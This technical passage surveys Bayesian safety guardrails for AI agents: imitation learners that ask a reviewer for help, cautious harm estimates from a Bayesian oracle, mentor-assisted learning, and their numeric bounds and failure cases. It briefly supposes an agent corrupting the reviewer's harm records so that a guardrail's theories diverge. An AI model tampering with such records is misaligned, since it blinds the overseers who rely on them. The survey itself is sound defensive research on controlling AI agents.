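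Prior weights can also serve caution directly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner that imitates a person in a world that never resets. For the team, the person could be its reviewer, and the candidates would be models of how the reviewer decides. For each action, the learner

1. weights the models by Bayes' theorem, using only decisions that the reviewer made;
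2. ranks them by weight, and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it;
3. gives each possible decision the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it;
4. asks the reviewer with whatever probability is left over.

A model with 1 percent of the weight hardly affects a weighted average, but it can stop the learner from allowing an action without asking. Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0 that the reviewer would allow an action. A weighted average would allow it with probability 0.91. With α = 0.02, the learner drops the last model, allows the action with probability 0.80, blocks it with probability 0.05 and asks with probability 0.15. With α = 0.005, it keeps the last model, so it never allows the action on its own and asks with probability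 0.95.

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, which matches how the reviewer decides. Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner keeps the true model throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/w. Their proof, like Liu and Li's for Thompson sampling, uses the fact that the true model's weight is unlikely to fall far below where it started. The chance that this weight ever falls below α is at most α/w, and the learner keeps every model whose weight is at least α.

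If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, the learner keeps the true model with probability at least 99 percent. As long as it does, it never takes an action on its own that the reviewer would never take in the same situation, because the lowest probability for that action is zero. This holds however many actions the learner takes and however much damage the action would do, so it protects against disaster much better than a limit on total loss does.

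The weakness is how often the learner may have to ask. If θₜ is the probability of asking in round t, and the reviewer has |𝒜| possible decisions, then

expected Σₜ θₜ³ ≤ (|𝒜|/α³) · (24/w + 12).

The limit is finite, so the learner must ask less and less often. But with two decisions and the values above, the limit is 4.8 quadrillion, so the learner could ask about every action in any realistic deployment. Even if w is 0.60 and α is 0.006, which keeps the risk of losing the true model at 1 percent, the limit is 480 million.

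A low prior weight therefore matters far more here than in Hedge's regret bound, which depends on the weight only logarithmically. Halving w, and α with it, can multiply the limit on asking by almost 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest starting with a period in which the reviewer makes every decision. This would usually raise the true model's weight before the learner begins to act, unless most of the models behave alike during that period.

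The guarantee is also weak for harmful events that the reviewer would cause rarely rather than never. Cohen and colleagues show that as an event becomes less likely under the reviewer, it also becomes less likely under the learner, but very slowly. With w = 0.60, α = 0.006 and 1,000 actions, their limit on the event's probability under the learner drops below 1 percent only if its probability under the reviewer is below about exp(−364,000).

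In practice, the learner may need much less help than these limits allow. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant that learns to recommend restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million models and a very cautious α of 10⁻¹⁴. It asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, though in most steps no client needed a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs.

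### Cautious estimates of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to decide whether to block an action. The candidates are theories of the world, and each gives a probability that the action will cause harm. The next table shows four theories and one proposed action.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
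|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.50% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.75 percent. A team that blocks actions above 1 percent would let this one through.

Bengio and colleagues propose two estimates that are more cautious. When the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, the team can use the theory with the highest value in the last column. Here that is theory 4, so the estimate is 50 percent and the team blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but their result doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

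When the data can change over time, the team instead uses the rule with α to select a set of theories, and takes the highest probability of harm in that set as its estimate. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low, for any action at any time. For 95 percent confidence when the true theory starts with a weight of 0.01, α must be below 0.0005. A theory with about one two-thousandth of the weight can then block an action.

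Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion, which ended the game. With α close to zero, the guardrail for changing data prevented most explosions, but only by rejecting almost every action. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as the plain average. The extra caution therefore brought no clear practical gain in this game.

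The experiment also shows that risk can accumulate over a run even when the risk of each action is limited. Even a guardrail that used the true theory had a high rate of explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10 percent chance of causing one. If every action carried that risk, a game of 25 actions would end in an explosion 93 percent of the time.

The prior matters permanently when the data can't separate two theories. Suppose one theory predicts whether an action is harmful, and another predicts whether the reviewer will record it as harmful. As long as the records are correct, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If the agent corrupts a record, the data favour the theory about records. A small α will probably keep both theories in the set until that happens. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail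 can try to block the first attempt to tamper.

### When no candidate is correct

The guarantees for both kinds of caution depend on a correct model being among the candidates and having positive prior weight. Unlike a regret bound, these guarantees apply to harm itself, but they can fail if every candidate is wrong.

Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and come from one source, the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But a theory can be close to the truth on ordinary data and badly wrong about harm. Suppose theory X describes everyday work slightly better than theory Y, by an average of 0.01 per action in log loss, but assigns zero probability to harm from a rare kind of attack. Y is right about the attack but wrong about some everyday details. If the two start with equal weights, after 1,000 ordinary actions X's weight is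 about 22,000 times Y's. With α = 0.0005, the guardrail then drops Y, the only theory that predicts harm from the attack.

Cohen and colleagues concede that no computer model of a person will match that person exactly. They think a close approximation could plausibly still keep bad events unlikely, but they have no proof. A team can include more models to improve its chances of having a good one, but each then gets less weight on average, which leads to more questions for the reviewer or more harmless actions blocked.

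Plaut and colleagues avoid a Bayesian prior by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions. Their learner runs Hedge over a mentor's possible policies, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to get labels for Hedge. It also asks whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action that Hedge now proposes. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each mistake.

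Access to a mentor is also provably not enough by itself. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that asks for help on a shrinking fraction of its actions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Most situations then lie in regions the learner never asked about, where it can only guess. Each wrong guess adds a small risk of catastrophe, and over a long run these risks accumulate to near certainty.

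If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the total extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where T is the number of actions and n is how many numbers describe a situation. For a million actions and n = 1, these formulas give a risk of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For n = 10, they give 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the learner would still ask about most actions. Because the mentor's policy must be in the class, this method too needs a correct candidate, though not a prior weight for it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) continues this work and also considers the total amount of irreversible damage instead of the chance of a single catastrophe.

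*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the guardrail idea for a neural network trained to approximate the weighted average over theories. The guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount. The network might underestimate harm, so the main theorem shows that the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most C · R. R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction.

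The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgements. In one illustration, harm requires 10,000 misjudgements, each with a probability of 1 percent. If they were independent, the chance of all of them would be 10^(−20,000). Language models' errors are often strongly correlated, but the theorem doesn't require independence. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet give a usable number.

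The safety claim is also relative to the weighted average over theories, not to the truth. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, a network that matches this average perfectly can still miss it. Small risks can also add up. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to the log odds of harm, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2 percent. The safety argument must therefore also assume that the total added risk stays acceptable even when the network matches the average perfectly, and developers would have to check this for each deployment.
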